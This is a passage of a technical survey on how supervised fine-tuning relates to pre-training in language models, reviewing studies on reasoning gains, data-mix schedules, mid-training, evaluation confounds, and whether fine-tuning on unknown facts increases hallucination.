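The best-known application of the test is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studied reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but worse when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach.

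The researchers read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to check whether they were lucky guesses. Among GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, 24 of 25 had at least one correct line of reasoning. For similarly hard AIME problems, 5 of 6 did, excluding one unclear case.

Yue and colleagues then applied the test to SFT by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the first model on traces from the much larger R1. This time the distilled model stayed clearly ahead of the base model at every number of attempts they tried. They conclude that it had learned new patterns of reasoning from R1.

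This is the most direct evidence that SFT can teach a skill, because if SFT had only improved reliability, the base model would have closed the gap. But the evidence comes from a single pair of models. Yue and colleagues also deliberately gave the base model no worked examples, and a better prompt might have revealed more of its ability. Finally, the comparison matches the number of attempts but not the computation used, because a distilled model typically writes much longer solutions, which give it more room to find and correct a mistake.

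The training set also had about 800,000 examples. The result therefore supports the view that a large amount of SFT on a stronger model's reasoning can teach new skills, but it doesn't change the interpretation of LIMO and s1. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites one other study, by Matsutani and colleagues, in which SFT expanded the set of problems a model could solve, and several that found mainly a change in behaviour.

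*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an attempt to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. The researchers represented each reasoning mechanism as a direction in the model's internal activity, and learned separately when to use each one. Adding these directions to the base model recovered much more of the performance of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning than of those distilled by SFT. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while SFT also changes the mechanisms.

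That agrees with Yue and colleagues' result, though the evidence is less direct. A failure to rebuild a distilled model shows that the chosen directions weren't enough, and a better method of finding them might succeed. Among the distilled models, recovery also improved with the size of the base model. The researchers attribute this to larger models already containing more of what SFT would add.

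## The view that the two stages are one training run with a changing data mix

In the data-mix view, if both stages minimise the same loss on the same network, then "pre-training" and "fine-tuning" are only names for the early and late parts of a data schedule. The selection view and the teaching view both assume that the two stages are clearly separate.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training in this way, as a sequence of phases. Each phase has its own data and objective and starts from the parameters that the previous one left behind. We can go a step further and let the data change continuously. Write $D_i$ for the sources of text and $w_i(t)$ for the share of source $i$ at training step $t$. The data at that step then come from

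$$D_t=\sum_i w_i(t)\,D_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i(t)=1$$

and the step lowers the cross-entropy on $D_t$. In the traditional recipe, the share of instruction data is 0 for trillions of tokens and then jumps to 1. The loss mask fits in too, since it is just a weight on each token. Nothing in the formula requires a jump, so a developer could equally well raise the share of instruction data gradually or include some from the first step.

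The order of the data matters, as well as the total amount of each kind. In the example of the question about France, the best probability for "Paris" was about 0.34 with the two data sets shuffled together, but it is close to 1 if the SFT data come last. The view is therefore defensible only as the claim that the schedule has no special point where one kind of learning stops and another begins. An ability that a model can acquire early in training but not late, however much suitable data it gets, would be evidence against it.

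### Mid-training

Many developers now add *mid-training* between the main pre-training run and SFT, which makes the boundary between the two stages less clear. This phase has a higher share of curated data, often including instructions and worked reasoning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), a report on the predecessor of Olmo 3, treats it as the last part of pre-training, when the learning rate is falling. According to *OLMoTrace* (2025), pre-training for the largest OLMo 2 model used 4,575 billion tokens, mid-training added 34 billion from new sources, and all later training, including reinforcement learning, used 1.6 billion.

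Ettinger and colleagues publish the whole recipe of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mid-training mix. It includes 5.0 billion tokens of FLAN's instruction data and 1.1 billion from Tulu 3 SFT, a supervised fine-tuning data set. Another 7.9 billion come from eight sources of synthetic reasoning, including traces from QwQ and Gemini models and an earlier version of Guha and colleagues' data. Together, these sources make up about 14 per cent of the mix.

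Olmo 3's base model has already trained on 6.1 billion tokens of instruction data, more than the 3.4 billion in Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT set. Whether FLAN counts as pre-training or fine-tuning data now depends on where in training a developer puts it.

### Instruction data from the first step

*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) converted whole pre-training corpora into instructions with answers and trained models only on those, without any ordinary documents.

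Patel and colleagues started with about 21.5 million queries from forums, search engines and chatbot logs. A small model turned about 18 million of these into templates by replacing specific names with descriptions, as in "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" A search model then matched each document to six templates it might answer. Another small model filled in the blanks and picked out an answer, at least 80 per cent of which had to come directly from the document. A judge model graded each question-answer pair from 1 to 5, and they kept those with a 4 or 5.

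In one of their examples, the document is an online discussion between people with diabetes about how often to floss. The pipeline produced the question "what effects does diabetes have?" and copied an answer about gum disease and dry mouth from the discussion, including its spelling mistakes.

An average document yielded about three pairs. Patel and colleagues limited the pairs to as many tokens as the original documents had, to compare models trained on equal amounts of text. They did this for two corpora, of about 23 billion and 300 billion tokens. They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, making four passes over the smaller corpus and one over the larger.

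The table gives accuracy on MixEval, a benchmark that combines questions from many older tests.

| Training data | 23-billion-token corpus | 300-billion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 17.8% | 24.0% |
| Questions and answers from earlier methods | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| FineInstructions | 31.7% | 33.0% |

A language model judge also rated the FineInstructions model's open-ended responses above the standard model's in 73.6 per cent of comparisons for the smaller corpus and 63.6 per cent for the larger.

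These models learned to answer instructions without first learning to predict ordinary documents. The selection view hardly applies to them, because fine-tuning had no earlier stage to select from. In the data-mix view, they are the case in which the share of instruction data is 1 throughout training.

But the experiment doesn't show that this schedule is better than the usual one, because none of the models had standard pre-training followed by instruction tuning. The standard model had to answer questions in a format with the labels "Instruction" and "Answer" without any SFT. Patel and colleagues inspected the responses and found that all the models answered well enough for a judge to grade them. Still, LIMA's thousand examples turned a much larger base model into a passable assistant, so a short SFT stage might close much of the gap.

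The results on individual tests make this more plausible. On the larger corpus, the FineInstructions model did about as well as the standard one on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall (20.9 against 20.4 per cent). It did much better on DROP, which asks about a passage in the prompt (38.0 against 13.6), and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge (45.2 against 28.0). DROP and MMLU account for nearly two thirds of the overall gain. The standard model's MMLU score is barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so its problem may have been the multiple-choice format rather than a lack of knowledge.

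Format can't explain all of the improvement. On the smaller corpus, the TriviaQA score rose from 3.2 to 13.2 per cent. Rewriting documents as questions may also help a model absorb the facts in them, and Patel and colleagues suggest that it keeps the model from training on page headers and other poor text.

A FineInstructions model with 300 million parameters scored 31.9 per cent on MixEval, close to the 33.0 per cent of a standard model with 7 billion. The smaller model probably knows less, so much of its score likely comes from practice at answering questions. At 7 billion parameters, FineInstructions raised the MixEval score to 42.6 per cent but slightly lowered the score on MT-Bench-101, which tests open-ended requests, from 4.4 to 4.3 out of 10.

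Patel and colleagues don't say whether they masked the instructions in the loss. They describe the method as conditioning the answer on the instruction, which would fit a response-only mask. If they did use one, their models learned from fewer tokens than the standard models, even though the total number of tokens was the same.

They also chose not to report *perplexity*, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, and concede that standard pre-training would probably do better on it. Each model predicts the kind of data it was trained on better than the other model does, and MixEval resembles the instruction data more than the standard pre-training data.

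The method also relied on models trained in the usual two stages. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters generated the examples used to train the pipeline's smaller models to make templates and answers, and those smaller models were also instruction-tuned Llama models. The text of the answers came mostly from the documents, but the instruction-tuned models determined what counted as an answer.

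### A small share near the end

Most developers who use instruction data in pre-training mix it with ordinary text, usually late in the run. Li, Zhang and colleagues at Bilibili measured the effect of such a mix in *Index SLM Technical Report* (July 2026). They trained a model with 1.9 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens. The models the report compares date from 2023 and 2024, so its absolute scores are mainly of historical interest.

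Two training runs continued from the same checkpoint for 50,000 steps with a decreasing learning rate. Both used natural text with extra books, papers and encyclopaedias, but in one run instruction data made up 7 per cent of the mix.

| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75% | 51.21% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.75% | 59.57% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.81% | 28.89% |
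| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20% | 18.29% |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 63.21% | 57.80% |

The instruction data added about 7 points on MMLU and more than doubled the score on GSM8K. The HellaSwag score fell, as we might expect for a test that only requires a plausible continuation, but this result isn't stable. Of the two full models that Li and colleagues released, the one trained with instruction data scored 18 points higher on HellaSwag than the one trained without it.

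The 7 per cent share of instruction data is a lot of text. If the two runs used the same batches of 4 million tokens as the main run, they each trained on 200 billion tokens, and the instruction data came to 14 billion, about four times the SFT set of Olmo 3 Instruct. The change from 43.75 to 51.21 per cent therefore doesn't show that a small amount of instruction data is enough to improve a base model.

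Li and colleagues also did the reverse, adding pre-training text to SFT. In the version that scored best overall, 40 per cent of the tokens came from the pre-training corpus. They also carried over the optimiser's internal state, a record of recent gradients that is normally reset. On their in-house test, which is scored from 0 to 3, ordinary SFT scored 1.793, carrying over the state raised this to 1.818, and adding pre-training text raised it to 1.929. The pre-training text improved writing and open-ended answers but lowered the scores for knowledge and mathematics, which they don't explain. The results at least show that a developer can treat SFT as a continuation of the same run, and that instruction data alone isn't always the best choice.

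Changes in the mix don't explain every jump in performance. Between 1.0 and 1.2 trillion tokens, with the data and the learning rate unchanged, the Index model's MMLU score rose from about 26 to about 33 per cent. Li and colleagues say they can't yet explain this. Because the score started near the level of guessing, the rise may mean that the model had learned to use the multiple-choice format. That would resemble the change in behaviour that instruction data produce, but it would have happened without any instruction data.

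### Training on the test task

Results like these make base models hard to compare. The two released Index models were trained the same way except for the instruction data. Averaged over six tests, the model without instruction data scored 50.61 per cent, about the same as Llama-2-7B at 50.79. The model with instruction data scored 64.92 per cent, above Llama-2-13B at 57.51. A reader who saw only the second score could easily conclude that Bilibili had found a much better architecture or a better way to filter web pages.

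Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe the general problem. A model is trained on the test task when its training data includes examples of the same kind of task, such as multiple-choice questions or short mathematical problems with a final answer, even if it has never seen the test questions. Developers may do this legitimately, since users want those abilities too, but it confounds comparisons with models whose developers did not.

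Suppose two models have the same knowledge and could each answer 60 per cent of a set of four-option questions. One has had practice with the format and scores 60 per cent. The other picks the right answer on only half of the questions it could answer and guesses on all the others, so it scores $0.30+0.70\times0.25=0.475$, or 47.5 per cent. The 12.5-point difference is due to practice with the format, since the models have the same knowledge. A brief fine-tuning stage on similar questions would remove it, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same task-related fine-tuning before comparing them.

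The difficulty also affects the argument between the selection and teaching views, because both compare a tuned model with its base model. SFT will seem to add little to a base model that was already trained on plenty of instruction data and much more to one that was trained on none, so the same SFT set can look like selection in the first case and teaching in the second. Developers rarely report whether they included instruction data in pre-training, as Li and colleagues point out, so outsiders often can't tell which case they are looking at.

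### A test of catching up

The proposed remedy also suggests testing the data-mix view by training two models that differ only in their early data on the same later data, to see whether they become equal. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment at NVIDIA in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, using worked reasoning in place of general instructions.

They trained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on 1 trillion tokens. The baseline had only a general corpus of web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, reasoning data in question-and-answer form made up 20 per cent of the mix:

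- a large and varied set of 336 billion tokens, with answers of about 550 tokens on average and uneven quality
- a small set of 1.2 million long solutions from Guha and colleagues, with answers of more than 10,000 tokens on average
- a combination of the two.

All four models then went through the same SFT on the small set of long solutions. Akter and colleagues trained another copy of the baseline on twice as much SFT data. The two columns of scores use different collections of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

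| Reasoning data in pre-training | Average before SFT | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70% | 29.92% |
| None, with twice the SFT data | – | 34.01% |
| Small set of long solutions | 54.98% | 37.33% |
| Large varied set | 64.09% | 46.70% |
| Both sets | 64.07% | 50.95% |

Even with twice the SFT data, the baseline stayed 3.3 points behind the weakest of the other models and 17 points behind the best. After reinforcement learning, the model with both sets still led the baseline by about 19 points on average, and it scored 45.2 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with the baseline's 12.3. Akter and colleagues conclude that SFT cannot make up for a lack of reasoning data in pre-training.

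Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The table for the catch-up test lists the baseline at 26.62 per cent, but elsewhere they report 29.92 for SFT on the same data as the other models. With 29.92 as the baseline, doubling the SFT data closed more than half of the gap to the weakest model, reducing it from 7.4 points to 3.3.

About three quarters of the remaining gap in the average came from LiveCodeBench, the only programming benchmark, where the baseline with doubled SFT was 10 points behind. It was 2.5 points behind on mathematics and slightly ahead on science, at 40.69 against 40.00 per cent.

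Doubling the SFT data also left the models with very unequal amounts of reasoning data. Reasoning data made up 20 per cent of the 1 trillion pre-training tokens, or 200 billion. Akter and colleagues don't give a token total for SFT, but they used 4.8 million samples, which would come to roughly 48 billion tokens if each were a long solution of about 10,000 tokens.

| Model | Reasoning tokens in pre-training | Reasoning tokens in SFT | Total |
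|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 48 billion | 48 billion |
| Baseline, doubled SFT | 0 | 96 billion | 96 billion |
| Any of the other three | 200 billion | 48 billion | 248 billion |

By this estimate, the baseline still had less than half as much reasoning data as the models it was meant to match. It was also trained on all of that data at the end, during SFT, when the learning rate was one sixtieth of the pre-training peak. The comparison therefore changes the amount of reasoning data, when it appears in training and the learning rate at once.

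To separate these, Akter and colleagues would have had to give the baseline the same 200 billion tokens in a long mid-training phase, after its general pre-training and at a comparable learning rate, and then the same SFT. If the baseline caught up, that would support the data-mix view. If it didn't, early reasoning data would seem to do something that late data can't, and the two stages would differ in more than name.

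### The same data, early and late

Another result from these experiments is harder to explain by the amount of data. In pre-training, the large varied set led to a higher average score than the small set of long solutions, 64.09 per cent against 54.98. In SFT, the long solutions did better, with an average of 44.99 per cent against 31.54 across the three models that had reasoning data in pre-training. Doubling the varied set in SFT left the average almost unchanged but lowered the mathematics score from 28.38 to 23.46 per cent.

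Answer length probably explains much of this. SFT comes last, so its data most strongly influence the form of the model's answers. Hard problems need long solutions, but a model that has just trained on 550-token answers will tend to write short ones. Short answers do less harm earlier in training, because the model can learn methods and facts from them and later learn from SFT to write at length.

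Akter and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. From the varied set, they selected only the answers longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2 per cent of the set. SFT on this subset raised the average from 32.84 to 42.66 per cent for the model whose pre-training had included the varied set. The selection also changed the mix of subjects, since three quarters of the long answers were about mathematics, so length isn't the only possible cause of the gain. The advantage of long solutions didn't extend to instruction-following, where SFT on the varied set did better, at 54.61 per cent against 43.56.

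Early data can also have effects that don't show until later. Before SFT, the model trained on both reasoning sets was no better than the one trained on the varied set alone. After identical SFT, it was ahead by 4.25 points. Akter and colleagues interpret this as a latent benefit of the long solutions. Alternatively, the tests before SFT may not have required long reasoning, and so missed a difference that was already there. Under either interpretation, a base model's scores can understate the value of its pre-training mix.

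A simple list of the data in a training run would not capture these results. The varied set was the best of the separate sets in one position and the worst in the other. The data-mix view can accommodate such results because it allows the schedule to matter, but only if a given kind of data has no fixed value. The terms "pre-training data" and "SFT data" are then still useful for distinguishing texts that work well early from texts that work well late.

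### How much of the first mix survives

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) examined whether the choice of early data still matters after SFT, which it might not if late data largely determine behaviour. They made nine pre-training mixes by combining three collections of web text with code and reference works. Web text made up 25, 45 or 65 per cent of each mix. They trained a 240-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model on each mix, then fine-tuned them all on the same instruction collection, Tulu-v2-mix.

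For each of 20 benchmarks, accuracy before SFT was correlated with accuracy after SFT across the nine mixes. The correlation averaged 0.59 for the larger models and 0.49 for the smaller ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the differences between mixes kept the same pattern after SFT, while one near 0 would mean that a model's score before SFT would not help predict its score afterwards.

The correlations behind these averages varied widely between benchmarks. For the larger models, the correlation was 0.99 on HellaSwag and 0.91 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. On WiC, where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was $-0.43$, so the mixes that scored higher before SFT tended to score lower afterwards. With only nine mixes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Nine of the 20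 benchmarks pass that threshold at the larger size, and eight of those nine test everyday or scientific knowledge.

The SFT data may explain the pattern. Tulu-v2-mix includes data from FLAN, so every model directly practices tasks such as inference and paraphrase during SFT, which could easily outweigh differences left by the web text. The models get much less practice at predicting how everyday situations continue, so their early differences on HellaSwag barely change.

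SFT in this study was also unusually long. The training settings for the larger models imply up to 13 billion tokens of SFT, counting repeats. Fan and colleagues report 52 billion tokens of pre-training, although their listed settings imply about 210 billion. Either way, SFT was a much larger share of the run than it is for Olmo 3 Instruct. If the effects of the early mix remain visible after this much SFT, they should be at least as visible after the shorter SFT stages developers normally use.

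That inference assumes larger models behave similarly, and some of Fan and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this. Replacing ordinary web text with text filtered for educational content raised accuracy on inference tasks by 5.0 points in the smaller models but lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger ones. Both differences shrank after SFT but persisted. All the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests scored by the probability of each option, so the study measures which answers a model favours, not the responses it would write. For the knowledge such tests can measure, SFT preserved much of the ranking from pre-training, even though every model finished training on the same data.

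## Can fine-tuning add facts?

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the pre-training mix's effects on everyday and scientific knowledge lasted best through SFT. This may be because SFT is a poor way of adding facts, or because the instruction data didn't contain the facts being tested. Facts are useful for distinguishing between selecting what a model has already learned and teaching it something new. A model can get through a long calculation by taking extra care at each step, but extra care can't supply the birth city of someone who appears nowhere in the training data.

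### Style without knowledge

In early 2023, developers often tried to copy ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its responses. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of ChatGPT this method copies. They collected about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT responses from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this data, computing the loss only on ChatGPT's responses.

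Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the models' responses to 255 new prompts as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models did much worse on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, where ChatGPT scored 31 per cent.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22% | 27% |

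LLaMA learned ChatGPT's style well from the conversations. Before fine-tuning, it wrote a list in 13 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT did. After fine-tuning on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81 per cent, almost as often as ChatGPT did when sampled a second time. GPT-4 rated 98 per cent of the fine-tuned model's responses as authoritative in tone, up from 57 per cent. In one example, the model answered a technical question with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong.

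The drop from 17 to 10 per cent could come from the style of the answers rather than a loss of facts. The benchmark accepts only an exact match, so a chatty answer can fail even if it contains the right name. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch of this kind. The gain in the last row most likely came from learning to give short answers rather than from new knowledge, because six thousand questions cover very little of Wikipedia.

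A larger base model improved the results in every row of the table. It also raised the ratings, which barely changed with more imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that modest fine-tuning trains a model to extract knowledge it already has, and that developers should work on better base models. They also repeat earlier writers' warning that imitating a more knowledgeable model could do harm, because its responses contain facts the smaller model lacks, and training on them may teach the smaller model to guess.

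### Fitting facts that the model does not know

To test that warning, one has to establish whether the model already has the fact in each training example. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024) did this for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They asked the model each question using ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

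| Category | Answers from the base model | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never right, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers right | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and fine-tuned the model on each for up to 50 passes. By the end, it answered every training question correctly. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to rely on its pre-training to answer them. They therefore treat a fall in test accuracy as a sign of *hallucination*, meaning false statements presented as fact.

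The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Test accuracy typically peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. As it fitted the rest, accuracy fell. A linear regression describes the relationship quite well, with an $R^2$ of 0.86:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

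Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted so far. If half the examples are unknown, fitting all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 points. In the run with such a training set, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0 per cent to 38.8 per cent at the end.

Training only on unknown facts did far more damage. Overall accuracy fell from 37.5 to 25.8 per cent, and accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent. Accuracy also fell on kinds of fact that the training data didn't cover. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

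Fine-tuning added the unknown facts in a narrow sense, since the model could repeat them when it was given the training question again. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test the same facts with reworded questions, so the experiment can't show whether the model could use them.

Fine-tuning on maybe-known facts gave a higher test accuracy (43.6 per cent) than fine-tuning on highly known facts, which the model knows perfectly (40.5 per cent). Most of the difference came from maybe-known test questions, where accuracy was 69.9 per cent after training on maybe-known facts and 60.1 per cent after training on highly known ones. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that SFT teaches more than style. The result is still compatible with selection in the broader sense, because the model became more reliable at recalling facts that a prompt could already bring out.

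### How the loss encourages guessing

As with the question about France, the loss on an answer depends on how likely the model is to state an answer at all, and how likely that answer is to be right. If every training response states an answer, every example raises the probability of stating one, whether or not the model has learned the fact. "I don't know" never appears as a target, so its probability falls towards zero even for questions where it would be the honest response.

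If a model doesn't know a fact, most of its loss on that fact remains even after it becomes more likely to answer (at least 4.6 nats for the model that lacked the fact about Paris). Every example trains the model to answer, but few examples teach any one fact, so the model learns to state answers long before it learns the correct ones.

This explains guessing about unknown facts, but not new mistakes about highly known ones. In the run with half the facts unknown, the model answered every test question both at its best point and at the end, so greater willingness to answer can't explain the later fall in accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to generate answers without drawing on its stored knowledge. Alternatively, storing the new facts may have damaged the old ones.

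There is some evidence for both explanations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, which looks like damage to other facts. It also cites a finding that fine-tuned models respond to unknown questions by imitating the responses to unknown facts in their training data, which looks like a learned habit.

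Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to all unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Over the whole test, it answered 36 per cent of questions correctly and 22 per cent incorrectly, compared with 43 and 57 per cent for the model trained on the original answers. Accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8 per cent with long training. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations, because the new labels removed both the unsupported assertions and the new facts.

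### Keeping the responses within the model's knowledge

Short questions about single facts are very different from ordinary instruction data, where one response may contain a dozen claims. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, August 2026) extended the test to such data with newer models. The study started with 3,468 crowd-sourced prompts and responses. GPT-5 mini split each response into separate claims and wrote five questions about every claim that required knowledge.

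The base model answered each question twice. Becker and colleagues counted a claim as known if at least two of the questions got a right answer and at most two got an answer that contradicted the claim. For Qwen 3 4B, 79.4 per cent of the claims counted as known. GPT-5 mini then rewrote the responses to leave out the other claims, or replaced a response with a refusal if too little remained.

One copy of the base model was fine-tuned on the original responses and another on the rewritten ones. Each copy then wrote short biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects, and an automatic system checked the claims against Wikipedia or web searches.

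| Qwen 3 4B | Original responses | Rewritten responses |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Biographies, supported claims | 5,061 (36.0%) | 2,561 (56.2%) |
| Other subjects, refusals | 2 | 55 |
| Other subjects, supported claims | 8,059 (76.6%) | 6,157 (84.2%) |

Going by the percentages, unsupported claims in the biographies fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000 while supported claims fell by half, so the model became more accurate mainly by making fewer claims. The supported share of Olmo 3 7B's biographical claims also rose, from 37.3 to 47.3 per cent, and its refusals rose from 3 to 120.

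On a test that mixes real questions with questions about invented things, training on the rewritten data raised the share of unanswerable questions the model refused from 50.7 to 79.1 per cent. The reported precision implies that the share of answerable questions it wrongly refused also rose, from about 24 to about 47 per cent. General ability hardly suffered, with the average score over four tests of programming, mathematics, instruction-following and common misconceptions falling from 69.8 to 68.9 per cent. The instruction-following score fell by 3.2 points, which Becker and colleagues attribute to the model refusing 30 of the 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing.

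Rewriting changes the length and wording of a response as well as its facts, so another comparison varied only the share of known claims. It used three versions of the data with the same prompts, each containing 302 refusals and 1,777 other responses.

| Known claims in the training responses | Supported claims in biographies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

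The last column is striking because all three models had seen equally many refusals. When the other responses contain only known claims, the model can learn to answer when it can recall something and to refuse when it can't. Unknown claims break that pattern because they also train the model to answer without recall. This fits well with the account of guessing. However, most of the harm already occurs at 50 per cent unknown claims, so it isn't proportional to their share, whereas in Gekhman and colleagues' regression it was. The responses with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter, which may have had a separate effect.

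More data of the usual kind didn't solve the problem. After SFT on Tulu 3, a much larger collection, only 34.4 per cent of Qwen 3 4B's biographical claims were supported. Training on the base model's own responses didn't help either, because those already contained false claims.

### Training examples that stay unlearned

If a model learns unknown facts slowly during SFT, an ordinary run may end before it has learned them all. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested for this in ten SFT data sets, using Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo 2 models. After the training loss had converged, they turned every training example into a multiple-choice question, with the original response as the correct answer, and had the model answer it several times. On average, the model consistently failed on 15.3 per cent of its training examples.

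This seems to conflict with Gekhman and colleagues' result, where the model eventually reproduced every answer. But they ran 50 passes, far more than usual, and tested the model in its training format. Xue and colleagues trained on free text and tested with multiple choice, so some of the 15.3 per cent may be examples that the model could reproduce in their original form.

Xue and colleagues attribute the failures to five causes:

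- The base model lacks knowledge that the example depends on.
- The example contradicts something the base model predicts with confidence.
- Two examples in the SFT data contradict each other.
- Later examples overwrite earlier ones.
- The example is rare or complex, and training ends too soon.

They tested the missing-knowledge explanation by trying to supply the knowledge. For each unknown entity, they retrieved about 20 related documents, mixed these with general text in a ratio of one to four, and continued pre-training on the mixture before repeating SFT. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial benchmarks rose by 9.4 to 14.1 per cent, while extra passes over the SFT data alone brought only marginal gains. The continued pre-training used the same next-token loss as the failed SFT, but its data included many texts about each entity.

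### One wording or many

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, isolated the effect of varied wording by inventing all the facts. They generated 100,000 fictional people with six attributes each, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and wrote a six-sentence biography for each person. They trained a small model from scratch on these biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

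With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it could answer the questions it had trained on, but it got only 9.7 per cent of the other half of the questions right. A model more than five times larger also failed, even after training on each biography 1,350 times.

Accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent when each person had five biographies with different wording and the sentences in random order. It was 41 per cent when only the wording varied and 70 per cent when only the sentence order varied.

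To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on single biographies, the classifiers could rarely identify the employer (about 2 per cent accuracy) until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The model had in effect learned that someone with this birth date, this university and this degree works at this company. A question that gives only the person's name lacks those cues. When the model had trained on varied and shuffled biographies, the classifiers could read all six attributes as soon as the name appeared.

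Two models can predict the same biographies almost perfectly yet differ greatly in the questions they can answer later. When the sentences always come in the same order, a model can lower the loss just as well by linking a person's employer to the preceding sentences as by linking it to the person's name. Shuffling the sentences removes that shortcut, because the name is then the only cue that always comes before the employer.

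The failure also happened during pre-training, when, on the selection view, a model acquires its knowledge. What SFT could do afterwards depended on how the facts had appeared in the pre-training data.

Mixing questions about half of the people into pre-training from the start also worked. The model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. This is the best evidence here that timing matters. However, this model saw the questions and biographies together, while the fine-tuned model saw the questions only after the biographies had ended. Repeating the biographies alongside the questions at the end might have worked just as well. Allen-Zhu and Li don't report a run that separates the effect of seeing the questions early from the effect of seeing them with the biographies.

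### New facts after pre-training

If varied wording is what counts, we should be able to add facts to a finished base model. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) tried this with 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. Llama 3 8B answered 39.49 per cent correctly without seeing the documents, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

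Further training on the documents themselves made the model slightly worse. Yang and colleagues then had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each document and describe how the items in every pair and every group of three were related. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as in the original documents. After two passes over this new text, with some general web text mixed in, the model scored 56.22 per cent. Paraphrases of the documents helped much less per added token.

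Without this training, the model scored 60.35 per cent when a search system put relevant passages into its prompt. Training therefore produced $16.73/20.86$, or 80 per cent, of the gain from search, a result that *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats. Combining training and search gave 62.60 per cent. GPT-4's own knowledge probably doesn't explain the improvement, because GPT-4 scored only 51.30 per cent without the documents.

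The rewritten texts are supposed to contain no facts beyond those in the documents. Yang and colleagues explain their value with a model in which training stores only links that a text states outright. If one sentence connects A with B and another connects B with C, the model learns those two links but not the one between A and C. A synthetic text about A and C states it. After $t$ such texts, the share of links that the model knows is roughly

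$$\text{Acc}(t)\approx p+C\left(1-\sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

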